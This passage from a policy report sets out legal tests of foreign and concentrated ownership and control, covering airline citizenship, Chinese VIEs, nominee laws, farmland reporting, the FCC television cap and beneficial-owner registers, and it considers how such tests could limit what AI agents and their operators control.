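Only an American citizen may run an airline on routes within the United States. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) lists what a company organised under American law needs to count as a citizen:

- American citizens own or control at least 75 percent of the votes.
- The president and at least two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers are American citizens.
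- American citizens have "actual control" of the company.

Foreigners may own up to 49 percent of an airline in total, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American*, so they can supply almost half the capital while holding at most a quarter of the votes.

The condition on officers and directors covers a company whose American shareholders let foreigners run it, while "actual control" covers one whose American managers answer to a foreigner. The department weighs all the circumstances, none decisive alone, to decide whether a foreigner has a substantial ability to influence the airline's activities. It proposed to clarify this policy in *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (May 2006), but withdrew the proposal and decided its next big case under the old approach.

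### Virgin America

That case involved an airline that Richard Branson's British company, the Virgin Group, set up in 2004. The group wrote the airline's business plan, hired its executives and arranged its aircraft, and then looked for American investors. In November 2005 an American investment company, VAI Partners, took 75 percent of the votes. The Virgin Group and two of its executives kept the other 25 percent, the legal maximum. One of the executives held only 100 shares, but they carried 154,543 votes, 13.6 percent of the total at the time.

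In December 2006 the department provisionally rejected the airline's application. It first disputed that the 75 percent was American-owned. VAI belonged mostly to companies that American hedge funds had set up, but much of those companies' money came from Cayman Islands funds and from partnerships with foreign members. The department normally checks the citizenship of the owners at every layer, and it treats a partnership with even one foreign partner as foreign.

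Suppose a partnership owns 75 percent of an airline, and a single foreign partner owns 2 percent of the partnership. Multiplying along the chain puts foreign ownership of the airline at 1.5 percent, but the layer-by-layer method counts all 75 percent as foreign-owned. The American sanctions rule is also all-or-nothing, but it disregards small stakes in an intermediate company instead of magnifying them. The department sometimes multiplies, as it had for Hawaiian Airlines, if the foreign investors are passive and each holds very little. It refused to do so here because Branson was extensively involved.

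The department also found that Branson and the Virgin Group had actual control. Branson had chosen the chief executive, Fred Reid, more than a year before the Americans invested. The group's loans gave it vetoes, and the American investors carried little or no risk until the airline had its certificate. The department concluded that the group had brought in the American investors to create "an impression of U.S. citizenship".

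The funding supports that reading. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) reports that the airline had received about $243 million by mid-January 2007. VAI had supplied $10 million, and the Virgin Group had supplied the rest, almost all as loans. The Virgin Group had therefore provided 96 percent of the money while holding 25 percent of the votes. VAI had promised about $109 million more, to be paid only when the airline was about to receive its certificate.

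The department put the trademark licence "at the very heart of this matter". Virgin America's whole business plan depended on the Virgin name, and the licence restricted its commercial decisions. According to the department, an American airline may license a foreign brand if its managers remain independent and the airline could survive without the brand.

Virgin America disputed most of these findings but offered extensive changes. The department provisionally accepted the changes in March 2007, with further conditions, and its *Final Order* (2007) approved the airline that May.

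| Objection in 2006 | Change the department accepted in 2007 |
|---|---|
| Foreign investors in the funds behind VAI | Separate funds or share classes that keep all foreign investors out of the airline |
| A chief executive whom Branson had chosen | A replacement within six months, with up to three more months for Reid as a consultant |
| The Virgin Group's influence over the board | Two Virgin directors instead of three, no right to seats on the pay committee, and a board that VAI reappoints after its own restructuring |
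| Aircraft contracts that the group had negotiated | No Virgin veto over contracts, and approval of the old ones by the other directors |
| Vetoes in the group's loans | No restrictions on dividends, certain borrowing or changes to the business |
| A restrictive brand licence | Freedom to fly under another name without paying royalties, even against Virgin Atlantic |
| The group's voting and consent rights | A voting trust for its shares and an end to its special voting powers |

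The directors appointed by the Americans had to confirm the voting trust's trustee. If those directors decided that the Virgin Group's interests conflicted with those of the other shareholders, the trustee had to vote the group's shares in the same proportions as everyone else's. If the others split 70 to 30, the group's shares would too, so they could not change the result.

A flight attendants' union objected that the airline would not exist without the Virgin Group's money. The department agreed, but decided that the loans no longer gave the group control once they carried no vetoes. It also did not count the group's warrants and convertible notes as votes until the group turned them into shares, whereas the Federal Reserve's rule for banks generally counts those potential shares from the start. Both decisions were generous to a lender the airline still depended on.

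Later events suggest that the conditions worked. In January 2010 the department reviewed the airline again and found that it was still under American control, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010). When Alaska Air agreed to buy Virgin America in 2016, Branson wrote that he could not stop the sale because the department had required some of his shares to be non-voting. In 2023, however, an English court ruled that Alaska owed the Virgin Group at least $8 million a year for the brand until 2039, although Alaska had stopped using the name.

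The condition on the brand licence would work well for AI agents. A company that relies on an AI agent for its ordering and accounts is much like an airline that relies on a foreign brand. An official could check whether the company can switch to another system without the operator's permission and without paying the operator for business the agent no longer handles.

### Control by contract: the variable interest entity

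Unlike the Virgin Group, which had to give up contract rights to satisfy a foreign-ownership cap, Chinese internet companies have used such rights to get round one. China restricts or bans foreign ownership in parts of the internet and media industries, but its start-ups wanted foreign capital. The web portal Sina found a contractual solution for its American listing in 2000, and Alibaba and Tencent later adopted it, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026).

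The solution takes its name from American accounting rules, which call a business a variable interest entity (VIE) if another company can control it and receive most of its gains and losses without owning most of its votes. Companies typically build the structure in this order:

1. Chinese citizens, often the founders, register a local company, which obtains the licence. They are its nominal shareholders.
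2. The founders set up a second company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. Foreigners buy its shares, and it may list in New York or Hong Kong.
3. The Cayman company sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in China, usually through Hong Kong. As a foreign-owned business, the subsidiary cannot hold the licence.
4. The subsidiary lends the nominal shareholders the money for their shares in the licensed company. Typically they can repay the loan only by handing over the shares.
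5. The nominal shareholders pledge their shares to the subsidiary as security and give it an option to buy them, cheaply, if the law ever allows.
6. They also sign a proxy that lets the subsidiary decide how to vote the shares.
7. The licensed company agrees to buy technology and advice only from the subsidiary, for a fee that takes up most or all of its profit.

If the licensed company has revenue of 100 million yuan and other costs of 70 million, a fee of 30 million leaves it with no profit. The fee goes to the subsidiary, which can pay it up the chain as dividends. The proxy gives the subsidiary the votes, and the pledge and the option discourage the nominal shareholders from selling to anyone else. The Cayman company can then include the licensed company's revenue in its own accounts, even though it owns no shares in the licensed company.

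A foreign investor in the Cayman company therefore has a share in a set of contracts but does not own any of the business that holds the licence. The investor may also have little control, because founders often keep most of the votes in the Cayman company. Moonshot AI's founder, Yang Zhilin, owns about 79 percent of the Chinese company, while investors including Alibaba and Tencent have put more than $2.2 billion into the offshore side, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026).

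BCCI hid its agreements with its nominees from regulators, whereas companies with VIEs describe theirs in their listing documents. Chinese authorities have known about the structure for more than two decades without clearly allowing or banning it. Robin Hui Huang, Youlu Yi and Sunny Xiyuan Li call this "strategic ambiguity" (abstract in *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). It has let companies raise foreign money while leaving the state free to object later.

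In December 2021, China's securities regulator came close to approving the VIE structure. Ren and Feng, in *China's new VIE rule eases concerns about overseas IPOs*, describe a draft rule that would let companies with VIEs list abroad if they registered and met compliance rules. Three days later, China's planning agency took a harder line on companies in sensitive sectors. It said that foreign stakes in them would have to be capped and that foreign investors could not take part in running them, according to The Star's *China tightens scrutiny of offshore listings in certain sectors* (2021). The agency thus combined a percentage cap with a test of who manages the company, as American airline law does.

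The filing system that followed in 2023 has made VIEs rare among new listings. Caixin reports that only 28 of the 470 offshore listings cleared by mid-April 2026 used one, and that these took about 475 days to approve, compared with 252 or fewer for other structures. The regulator denied banning VIEs. Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, advises companies to use the structure only where necessary, because China has no uniform guidance on which industries may use it. In November 2026 the regulator told some law firms that it would not approve listings outside mainland China by "red-chip" companies, which are registered abroad but run businesses in China, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). Companies with VIEs are normally red-chip companies.

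### When a nominal shareholder refuses

The contracts work as long as the people who signed them cooperate. In 2010 GigaMedia, a Taiwanese games company listed in New York, tried to replace Wang Ji, the head of its Shanghai business, T2CN. Wang refused to leave and kept the company's official seals and registration documents. In China a company's seal can bind it as a signature does elsewhere, so GigaMedia could no longer direct the business or obtain its financial records, and it had to remove T2CN from its accounts.

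The next year Yahoo, then a large shareholder in Alibaba, disclosed that Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ma had also ended the contracts that tied Alipay to Alibaba, arguing that Alipay needed purely Chinese ownership to get a payment licence. Under a settlement in July 2011, Alibaba was to receive between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was sold or listed, but it did not regain control of Alipay.

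A listed company can ask a Chinese court or arbitrator to enforce the pledge or the option. It cannot take the shares itself, because the foreign-ownership cap still applies, so it has to find another Chinese citizen to hold them. A court might also refuse to enforce the contracts. In 2012 China's Supreme People's Court held that a Hong Kong company's agreement to invest in a bank through a mainland company was void because the agreement concealed an unlawful purpose, but in 2016 it upheld a contract in a dispute involving a VIE in education.

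The contractor in the shop example could defect more easily than Wang or Ma. If the contractor kept the $200,000 and ignored the agent's messages, the agent could not sue, and its operator might have no contract to rely on. A control test could still count the $200,000 as long as the contractor obeyed. Similarly, GigaMedia's accounts included T2CN while the arrangement worked and left it out when it failed. But an official may not learn whether a nominee would obey until the nominee receives an unwelcome order.

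### Nominees in Thailand and the Philippines

In many countries, foreign investors use a much simpler arrangement than a VIE, in which a local person agrees to appear as the owner. Thailand treats a company as foreign if foreigners hold at least half of its share capital, and a foreign company needs permission to enter many service businesses. A Thai who helps a foreigner avoid this limit by holding shares for them can go to prison for up to three years. But the definition counts capital, not votes, so a company can give its Thai shareholders 51 percent of the capital and a much smaller share of the votes and still count as Thai.

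Since 2006 the Thai company registry has asked for evidence of where Thai shareholders got their money if foreigners hold at least 40 percent of a new company or if a foreigner can sign on its behalf. The evidence can expose a driver or a cleaner who supposedly invested millions of baht. It is less useful if the foreigner gave the nominee the money well in advance.

In 2025 Thailand's Commerce Ministry selected nearly 47,000 companies for nominee checks. It also reported about 850 nominee cases since September 2024. The ratio of the two figures, just under 2 percent, is not the rate of nominee ownership, because the ministry chose companies that looked risky and a case is an accusation, not a conviction. The figures also omit nominees whom nobody suspected, and a rise in cases could reflect more inspections rather than more nominees.

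The Philippines has had a law against nominees, whom it calls dummies, since 1936. The constitution requires Filipinos to own at least 60 percent of any company that owns land or exploits natural resources. Under the Anti-Dummy Law, a citizen who lends their name to evade such a limit faces 5 to 15 years in prison. The law also bars foreigners from taking part in managing a restricted business, with exceptions for authorised technical staff and for directors in proportion to the permitted foreign stake. A foreign manager can therefore break the law without owning a share, and a foreign operator whose AI agent ran a Philippine mine might do so too.

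The Philippine Supreme Court considered layered ownership in *Narra Nickel v. Redmont* in 2014. A Canadian company, MBMI Resources, owned about 40 percent of McArthur Mining, the most a foreigner could own. A Philippine holding company owned almost all the rest, but MBMI owned a third of that company too. The usual Philippine method treats a company that is at least 60 percent Filipino as entirely Filipino, which would have put McArthur just within the limit. But the court noticed that the holding company's main Filipino shareholder had paid nothing for its shares, while MBMI had paid for nearly everything. Because of such doubts, it multiplied the ownership shares along the chain, which gave MBMI about 60 percent of McArthur (40 percent directly, plus a third of the other 60).

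In this case, as in Virgin America's, the authorities chose how to calculate ownership in response to suspicious facts. The same approach could work for AI agents. An official could normally accept the recorded owners but trace the money and the instructions if, for example, a company's only shareholder had received a fee for holding the shares.

### Farmland and "decision-making authority"

The US Department of Agriculture has proposed a test that does not depend on shares. A 1978 law requires foreigners to report their interests in American farmland within 90 days. The law sets no cap, but it also requires some American companies to report, so the department has to decide how much foreign influence makes an American company count as foreign.

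An American company currently has to report if a foreigner, or a group of foreigners acting in concert, holds 10 percent of it, or if unconnected foreigners together hold 50 percent. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026) on June 25, would lower the 50 percent threshold to 10 percent. It would also count any interest, however small, held by a "foreign adversary", a category that covers people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

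The proposal would also add beneficial owners, however small their stake. A beneficial owner would be any foreigner who "exercises decision-making authority" over the land or the company that holds it, directly or through any contract, understanding or relationship. This includes the power to direct the sale, lease or use of the land. The department gives the example of a foreign non-profit organisation that buys farmland, whose directors have no financial interest in the land but decide what happens to it.

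Securities law bases beneficial ownership on the power to vote or sell shares, while the farmland test bases it on control over the land itself. The farmland test would suit AI agents better, since an agent can run a farm through a management contract without influencing any shareholder vote. If a foreign firm's agent decided what an American farmer planted and which fields to lease out, the firm might count as a beneficial owner of the land.

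It might also count if the agent merely gave advice that the farmer usually followed, because the proposal does not define "decision-making authority", as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *USDA Proposes Major Overhaul of AFIDA Rules* (2026). The proposal also has no exemption for investors' common rights to approve budgets or block a sale, which protect their money without putting them in charge. It leaves unclear whether one foreign director on an American board has authority that only the whole board can exercise. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, notes that several people might file reports about the same land and that the department has not explained how it would reconcile them.

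The Federal Reserve dealt with a similar problem by listing the vetoes that suggest control and the rights that do not, and the Department of Agriculture could do the same in its final rule. The rule only requires reports, but the penalties for breaking it are large. The penalty for a late report is already 0.1 percent of the value of the foreigner's interest for each week it is late, up to 25 percent, and the department wants to raise the weekly rate. The department had received 46 comments when the comment period closed on August 10, 2026. The existing percentages apply unless it adopts a final rule.

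## Media-ownership caps: attribution rules, partner companies and repeal

The airline and farmland tests concern control over property. Media-ownership caps limit the power to decide what large numbers of people see and hear, so they could be a model for limiting an AI agent's influence as well as its assets. The best-known American example is the national television cap, which bars a company from owning commercial stations that together reach more than 39 percent of the country's households.

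The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses American broadcasters and enforces the cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Media Ownership Rules* (2018), its aims include a variety of viewpoints and several independently owned outlets in each area. For decades, broadcasters have stretched the ownership rules using a generous counting method and partners that held licences for them. In August 2026 the FCC voted to repeal the cap.

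### Counting households

The cap limits a company's potential audience. The ratings company Nielsen divides the country into 210 television markets. To calculate a company's reach, the FCC adds up the television households in every market where the company has a station and divides by the national total. A station in New York adds about 6 percent, whether it leads the ratings or has hardly any viewers. Each market counts only once, so a second station in New York adds nothing. A separate rule limits how many stations a company can own in one market.

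An official can check a company's reach with a list of its stations and a table of households, but influence is much harder to measure. An equivalent measure for AI agents might count the people whose inboxes or news feeds an agent can post to. That count would be easy to verify but would not show whether the agent had changed anyone's mind.

Stations broadcast on two bands, VHF and UHF, and analogue UHF signals reached fewer homes. When the FCC first adopted a household cap in 1985, it therefore counted only half of the households in a UHF station's market, as the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft of the repeal order, recounts. If V is the percentage of households in markets where a company has a VHF station, and U is the percentage in markets where it has only UHF stations, then

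counted reach = V + U/2

A company with only UHF stations could reach 78 percent of households and still comply, because half of 78 is 39. A company with VHF stations in markets that contain 20 percent of households could add UHF stations in markets with another 38 percent, for a real reach of 58 percent.

The technical reason for the discount disappeared in June 2009, when stations finished switching to digital signals. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016 but brought it back the next year, under new leadership. It argued in *National Television Multiple Ownership Rule* that the discount and the cap were too closely linked to review separately. Within weeks, the broadcaster Sinclair announced a bid for its rival Tribune that would have given Sinclair stations in markets with about 72 percent of households.

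Limits on AI agents would probably need conversion factors too, for example to compare different kinds of computer chips. The UHF discount outlived its purpose by 17 years, partly because companies had built their businesses around it. Lawmakers could avoid this by making such factors expire unless someone justifies them again.

### Which interests count

The cap applies to stations in which a company has a "cognizable interest", meaning a stake or contract that the FCC's attribution rules treat as ownership. The FCC added several of these rules after broadcasters found forms of influence that the existing rules did not cover.

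| What counts as ownership | Evasion it addresses | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent or more of a licence holder's votes | Influencing a station through a minority stake | The FCC raised the threshold from 1 percent for widely held companies in 1984 |
| 20 percent or more of the votes, for banks, insurers and investment funds | Using a supposedly passive stake to gain influence | The FCC raised the threshold from 10 percent in 1999 |
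| More than 33 percent of a station's combined debt and equity, if the investor has another outlet in the same market or supplies over 15 percent of the station's programming | Gaining influence through loans and non-voting shares | The FCC adopted the rule in 1999 and relaxed it for investments in some small businesses in 2008 |
| An agreement to program more than 15 percent of the weekly hours of another station in the same market | Running a second station without owning it | The FCC extended the rule from radio to television in 1999 but gave older agreements an exemption |
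| An agreement to sell more than 15 percent of the weekly advertising time of another station in the same market | Controlling a station's income while leaving its programming alone | The FCC adopted the rule for television in 2014 and repealed it in 2017 |

The first rule has a large exception. A minority stake does not count if a single other shareholder holds most of the votes, so a broadcaster can own 49 percent of a station without it counting toward the broadcaster's cap if one person owns the other 51. The FCC tried to end this exception in 2001 but suspended the change after a court rejected a similar one for cable companies. The exception makes sense only if the majority owner is independent of the broadcaster.

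The debt-and-equity rule also has a gap, because FCC staff have generally not counted loan guarantees. Suppose a station has $100 million of debt and equity combined. A broadcaster that owns another station in the same market has lent it $25 million and holds $10 million of its non-voting shares. The total is 35 percent, so the station counts as the broadcaster's. If the broadcaster instead guarantees an $80 million bank loan to the station, the staff would generally count nothing, because the bank is the lender, even though the bank may have made the loan only because of the guarantee. In 2014 the staff announced that they would look closely at deals that combined such a guarantee, or an option to buy the station, with an agreement to help run it. They withdrew the announcement in 2017.

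The rule on advertising sales was even less stable. The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2018) records its repeal. A federal appeals court then struck down the whole repeal order, and the FCC's *2010/2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* put the old rules back in force. After the Supreme Court overruled the appeals court in 2021, the FCC removed the rule again. Whether a contract to sell another station's advertising counted as ownership could therefore depend on the year, even if the two companies had changed nothing.

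Agreements to share news production, equipment or office work have never counted on their own, but since 2016 stations have had to publish them.

The 15 percent tests would be a useful model for AI agents because they measure how much of a business's work someone else does. They also do not require a shareholding, unlike the Federal Reserve's presumptions based on business relationships. An official could similarly measure the share of a firm's purchases, prices or published articles that an agent decides. But the broadcasting tests apply only if both stations are in the same market, which later mattered in New York.

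### Sinclair and Cunningham

Partner companies, which critics call "sidecars", hold licences for stations that a larger broadcaster runs. Broadcasters first used them to get around the limit on how many stations a company could own in one market. In 1991, when that limit was one, Sinclair bought a second station in Pittsburgh. It sold its first to that station's manager, Edwin Edwards, helped finance his purchase, and later programmed the station under an agreement with him.

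Edwards later led Glencairn, a company that acquired stations in other cities where Sinclair already had one. He controlled its votes, but most of its equity belonged to Carolyn Smith, the mother of the brothers who controlled Sinclair, and to trusts for her grandchildren. Glencairn held the licences, and Sinclair supplied much of the programming.

In 2001 the FCC found that Sinclair had taken control of Glencairn without permission while the two companies were arranging purchases. It fined each company $40,000 but let most of their proposed deals go ahead. Glencairn changed its name to Cunningham the following year and continued to work with Sinclair. Sinclair guaranteed Cunningham's bank debt, had options to buy the company and included Cunningham's results in its own accounts.

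Sinclair later also tried to use friendly buyers to comply with the national cap. To get approval for its merger with Tribune, it planned to sell WGN, a large Chicago station, for $60 million to Steven Fader, a business associate of its chairman, David Smith. Sinclair would have kept running WGN and had an option to buy it back. It also planned to sell stations in Dallas and Houston to Cunningham. In July 2018 the FCC questioned whether Sinclair would really give up these stations and sent the deal to a hearing. Tribune abandoned the merger the next month.

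In 2020 Sinclair paid the FCC $48 million to settle three matters, including an investigation into what it had told the agency about the sales. It was the largest penalty a broadcaster had ever paid the FCC, and 600 times the combined fines of 2001. Losing the merger probably cost Sinclair more than the penalty did.

### Nexstar, Mission and WPIX

Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, has a similar relationship with Mission Broadcasting, a private company that holds the licences for more than two dozen stations. Nexstar provides services to the stations, sells advertising for many of them, has guaranteed Mission's bank debt and holds options to buy the stations.

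For accounting purposes, Mission is a variable interest entity, like the licensed Chinese companies described earlier, and Nexstar includes Mission's revenue in its own accounts. Nexstar has therefore told investors that it has a controlling financial interest in Mission, while telling the FCC that Mission controls its own stations. Both statements can be true, because the FCC looks at who controls a station's programming, staff and finances instead of applying the accounting test. But a regulator could treat the statement to investors as a reason to check the statement to the FCC.

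The FCC did investigate WPIX, a station in New York. When Nexstar bought Tribune in 2019, after Sinclair's bid failed, it had to sell WPIX to stay within the national cap. It sold the station to another broadcaster, Scripps, but kept an option to buy it back and later transferred that option to Mission. Mission used the option to buy WPIX for $75 million at the end of 2020 and let Nexstar program the station.

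An agreement to program a whole station would normally count as ownership, but the attribution rule did not apply because Nexstar had no other station in the New York market. WPIX broadcasts on VHF, so counting it would have added its full reach, about 6 percent, to Nexstar's total, which was already close to the 39 percent cap.

In March 2024 the FCC looked beyond the agreement and found that Nexstar had apparently taken control of WPIX without permission, and had apparently broken the national cap as a result. It proposed fines of about $1.2 million for Nexstar and $612,000 for Mission. It also proposed that Mission sell WPIX within a year, either to an independent buyer or to Nexstar, if Nexstar first sold enough other stations. Together the fines were about 2.4 percent of what Mission had paid for the station, so the sale was the more serious threat. The case was still open two years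 later, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026). By then Nexstar was asking for permission to exceed the cap.

### The waiver for Nexstar and Tegna

In August 2025 Nexstar agreed to buy Tegna, another large station owner, for $6.2 billion. The combined company's counted reach would be 54.5 percent. Its stations would cover about 80 percent of the country, according to Johnson (2026), in *FCC Removes Key Limit On Media Ownership*. These figures imply VHF stations in markets with roughly 29 percent of households and only UHF stations in markets with another 51 percent, which the discount counts at half (29 + 51/2 = 54.5). Even if every station had been UHF, the counted reach would have been about 40 percent, above the 39 percent cap.

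On March 19, 2026, the FCC's Media Bureau approved the purchase, waiving the cap and, in 23 markets, the local limit. Nexstar promised to sell six stations, expand local news and offer cable and satellite companies a temporary extension of their current rates. The agency's announcement (FCC 2026) stressed that Nexstar would own less than 15 percent of the country's television stations, a measure that counts a small-town station the same as one in Dallas. Regulators could describe the same company's size as 80, 54.5 or under 15 percent, and they would have similar choices in applying a cap on AI agents unless the law fixed one measure in advance.

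Cable associations argued that the WPIX case raised doubts about Nexstar's other partnerships. The Media Bureau answered that its waiver made this argument moot. Opponents also appealed the approval itself, but a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their appeals on July 9 at the FCC's request (Jacobson, 2026, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*).

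An antitrust case had more effect. A group of states and DirecTV, a satellite company that pays broadcasters to carry their stations, sued to stop Nexstar and Tegna from combining. Nexstar completed the purchase, but a federal judge in California ordered it to keep Tegna's assets and operations separate until the case is decided. In July Nexstar asked an appeals court to narrow this nationwide injunction (Patton, 2026, *Nexstar Urges Appeals Court to Narrow Nationwide TEGNA Merger Injunction*).

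The judge then learned that three Nexstar officials had joined Tegna's board. On August 6 the judge ruled that the injunction bars Nexstar executives and others affiliated with the company from serving as Tegna directors, and criticised the companies for not disclosing the appointments (Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies*). Bastidas (2026), in *Judge Says Nexstar Violated Tegna Merger Preliminary Injunction With Board Appointments*, describes the appointments as a violation of the injunction.

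Nexstar thus owns Tegna but may not run it. In the case of WPIX, the FCC found that Nexstar had apparently run a station it did not own. A court could use an injunction like the one covering Tegna for AI agents, letting an operator keep a company but forbidding the operator's agent to give the company instructions. Someone would have to keep checking compliance, though, as the board appointments show.

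Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard arguments about the injunction on November 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). The trial is due to start in early July 2027 (Law360, *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*).

### Who can repeal the cap?

On the same day as the ruling about Tegna's board, the FCC voted 2 to 1 to repeal the national cap. The FCC (2026) said it would instead review large deals case by case and approve those that serve the public interest. Under the official notice, which the FCC (2026) published on November 12, the cap formally remains in force until the repeal takes effect on January 11, 2027.

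The FCC and Congress have struggled over national limits for four decades. In 1984 the FCC proposed to phase out its limit on the number of stations a company could own, but Congress stopped it. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the household cap from 25 to 35 percent. The FCC raised it again in 2003, to 45 percent, and the next January Congress amended the 1996 law to set the cap at 39 percent. That was just high enough for the owners of CBS and Fox, which had already passed 35 percent, to keep their stations.

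The FCC argues that Congress only told it to change its own rule, and that it can therefore change the rule again. It relies on a 2002 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., called the 35 percent figure only a "starting point" for further review.

In her dissent from the repeal, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2026) points out that the court decided this case before the 2004 law. The 35 percent cap was a starting point because the law then required the FCC to review it every two years, and Congress removed the cap from those reviews in 2004. The 2004 law also gives a company that exceeds 39 percent by acquiring a station two years to get back under the limit, and it bars the FCC from "forbearing", or declining to enforce the limit. Gomez argues that Congress must have considered the cap a statute, because forbearance applies only to statutes.

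This last argument is weak, because the general law on forbearance covers regulations as well as statutes. The two-year deadline is harder for the FCC to explain, because Congress would have had little reason to create a lasting duty to sell stations above 39 percent if it expected the FCC to be free to abolish the limit. But Congress could have written that no company may exceed 39 percent, and instead it reused the phrase "modify its rules" after a court had read it as leaving the FCC room to act.

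The dispute crosses party lines. Tom DeLay, a former Republican leader in the House who negotiated the 39 percent figure, says only Congress can change it, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz has expressed doubts about the FCC's authority. The FCC replies that its chairs from both parties have claimed this power.

In late November a coalition of unions and non-profit groups asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the repeal while it considers their challenge (The NewsGuild, 2026). *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the American Television Alliance, which represents cable and satellite companies, and NCTA, the cable industry's trade association, filed similar challenges in Washington.

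### Would viewers gain from repeal?

Supporters of repeal argue that the cap restricts broadcasters while their main competitors, streaming services, can operate nationwide without a limit. Streaming services reach more than 80 percent of American adults. Big networks such as NBC and Fox once depended on local stations to carry their programmes but can now stream them directly to viewers, which leaves the stations with less bargaining power. The FCC expects larger station owners to attract more investment, negotiate better terms and spend more on local news. It also argues that a fixed cap blocks good deals along with bad ones.

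Opponents doubt that the savings would go into local journalism. Gomez describes the biggest station owners as national companies that increasingly dictate what local stations show. A 2019 study by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain gives this concern some support. They compared stations that Sinclair bought in 2017 with others in the same markets and found that the purchases increased coverage of national politics at the expense of local politics and shifted coverage to the right. The study suggests that ownership can change what viewers see, but it covers only one buyer and does not show that every large owner would act the same way.

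The Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), filed with nine other cable associations, predicts that larger broadcasters will charge cable companies more to carry their stations, that subscribers' bills will rise and that disputes will cause more blackouts. The associations' members pay these fees, so they have an interest in the outcome, as Nexstar does. The associations also observe that FCC staff had declined to consider the fees when reviewing individual mergers, on the grounds that they belonged in a general rule, but the repeal order leaves them to individual merger reviews.

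For AI agents, the most important objection to case-by-case review is that it gives the regulator too much power. A broadcaster knows what it may buy under a fixed cap, but under case-by-case review it needs approval from officials who may want something in return. *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap* (Manfredi, 2026) cites an expert who warned that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, could use this power to extract concessions from broadcasters. The United Church of Christ's media ministry accuses the agency of already trading merger approvals for political gain. A regulator who judged each AI agent's influence case by case would have similar power over the agent's operator, including over what the agent tells people.

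### Avoidance, concealment and waiver

The television cap has failed in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

The methods companies use to avoid the cap within its own terms are largely public. The UHF discount was in the rules, and partner companies' agreements appear in public files. Researchers can therefore count these agreements, which is rarely possible with nominees. The Pew Research Center found service-sharing agreements in at least 94 of the 210 television markets in 2014, up from 55 in 2011. These figures don't measure evasion, because many of the agreements leave the licence holder in charge. To stop avoidance, a regulator has to change what the test counts, for example by including loan guarantees or programming agreements in any market.

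Regulators need evidence and penalties to deal with concealed ties. The FCC already had the power to look behind Sinclair's sale of WGN, but it needed to know about the ties between Fader and Smith, which a broader definition of ownership would not have revealed. No one knows how many partner companies hide such ties, because the known cases come from contested mergers and investigations.

Waiver and repeal are different because the company hides nothing and the authority itself decides that the limit should not apply. A better control test cannot prevent this. If lawmakers capped what AI agents may control, operators would probably ask for exceptions as Nexstar did, by pointing to larger or less regulated competitors. Lawmakers could make exceptions harder to obtain by writing the numerical limit into a statute, stating who may change it and requiring a public vote on every waiver. Agency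 staff granted Nexstar's waiver without a vote by the commissioners.

The FCC left 60 days between publishing the repeal and putting it into effect, which gave opponents time to ask a court to stop it. The waiver had no such delay, and Nexstar completed its purchase before any court had ruled on whether the FCC could waive the cap. An AI agent could acquire accounts and contracts much faster than a broadcaster can buy stations, so any exception to its limit should take effect only after a court has had time to review it.

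## Registers of beneficial owners and how often false or missing declarations are found

Over the past decade many governments have set up registers of beneficial owners, in which companies must name the people who own or control them. Officials who suspect that someone secretly owns or controls a company could start by checking the register. But it contains only what companies declare, and BCCI's nominees could have made false declarations there, just as they lied to the Federal Reserve. A register's usefulness depends on who checks it and how often the declarations are false.

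### What companies declare and what officials check

A company must first identify its beneficial owners, usually by applying both a 25 percent threshold and a facts-based test of control. It then reports their names and other details to the registrar and updates this information when it changes.

Britain calls these owners "people with significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that the term covers anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and anyone who otherwise influences key decisions. One of its examples is a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves major financial decisions. Knobel found that Argentina, Botswana, Ecuador and Saudi Arabia set a much lower threshold, requiring companies to register anyone with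 even one share. A low threshold makes it pointless to split a holding among relatives to avoid registration, but it doesn't help if the registered holders are nominees who claim the shares as their own.

Officials can check whether a declared owner exists and whether that person really is the owner. *Predictions and facts*, by Open Ownership, a non-profit that helps governments build registers, recommends verifying both. The contractor in the shop example would pass the first check with a genuine passport, and would fail the second only if an official knew about the agreement with the shop's agent. Open Ownership also expects that AI agents could form companies and file declarations themselves, and it suggests that registrars require directors and beneficial owners to be verified humans.

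Knobel proposes pressuring the parties instead, by making contracts that affect votes or profits unenforceable unless they are on the register. That would seriously threaten investors in a VIE, who depend on contracts. It would matter less to the shop's agent, which could not take the contractor to court anyway.

### Britain: a public register with identity checks

Britain opened its register to the public in 2016. For years Companies House, the British registrar, accepted declarations without proof. One declared owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another was a Mr XXXXXX (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*).

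Identity checks became compulsory on November 18, 2025. A new company's directors must now verify their identity before it can be registered, and its beneficial owners must do so within 14 days after registration. Companies House phased in the checks for existing companies over the following year.

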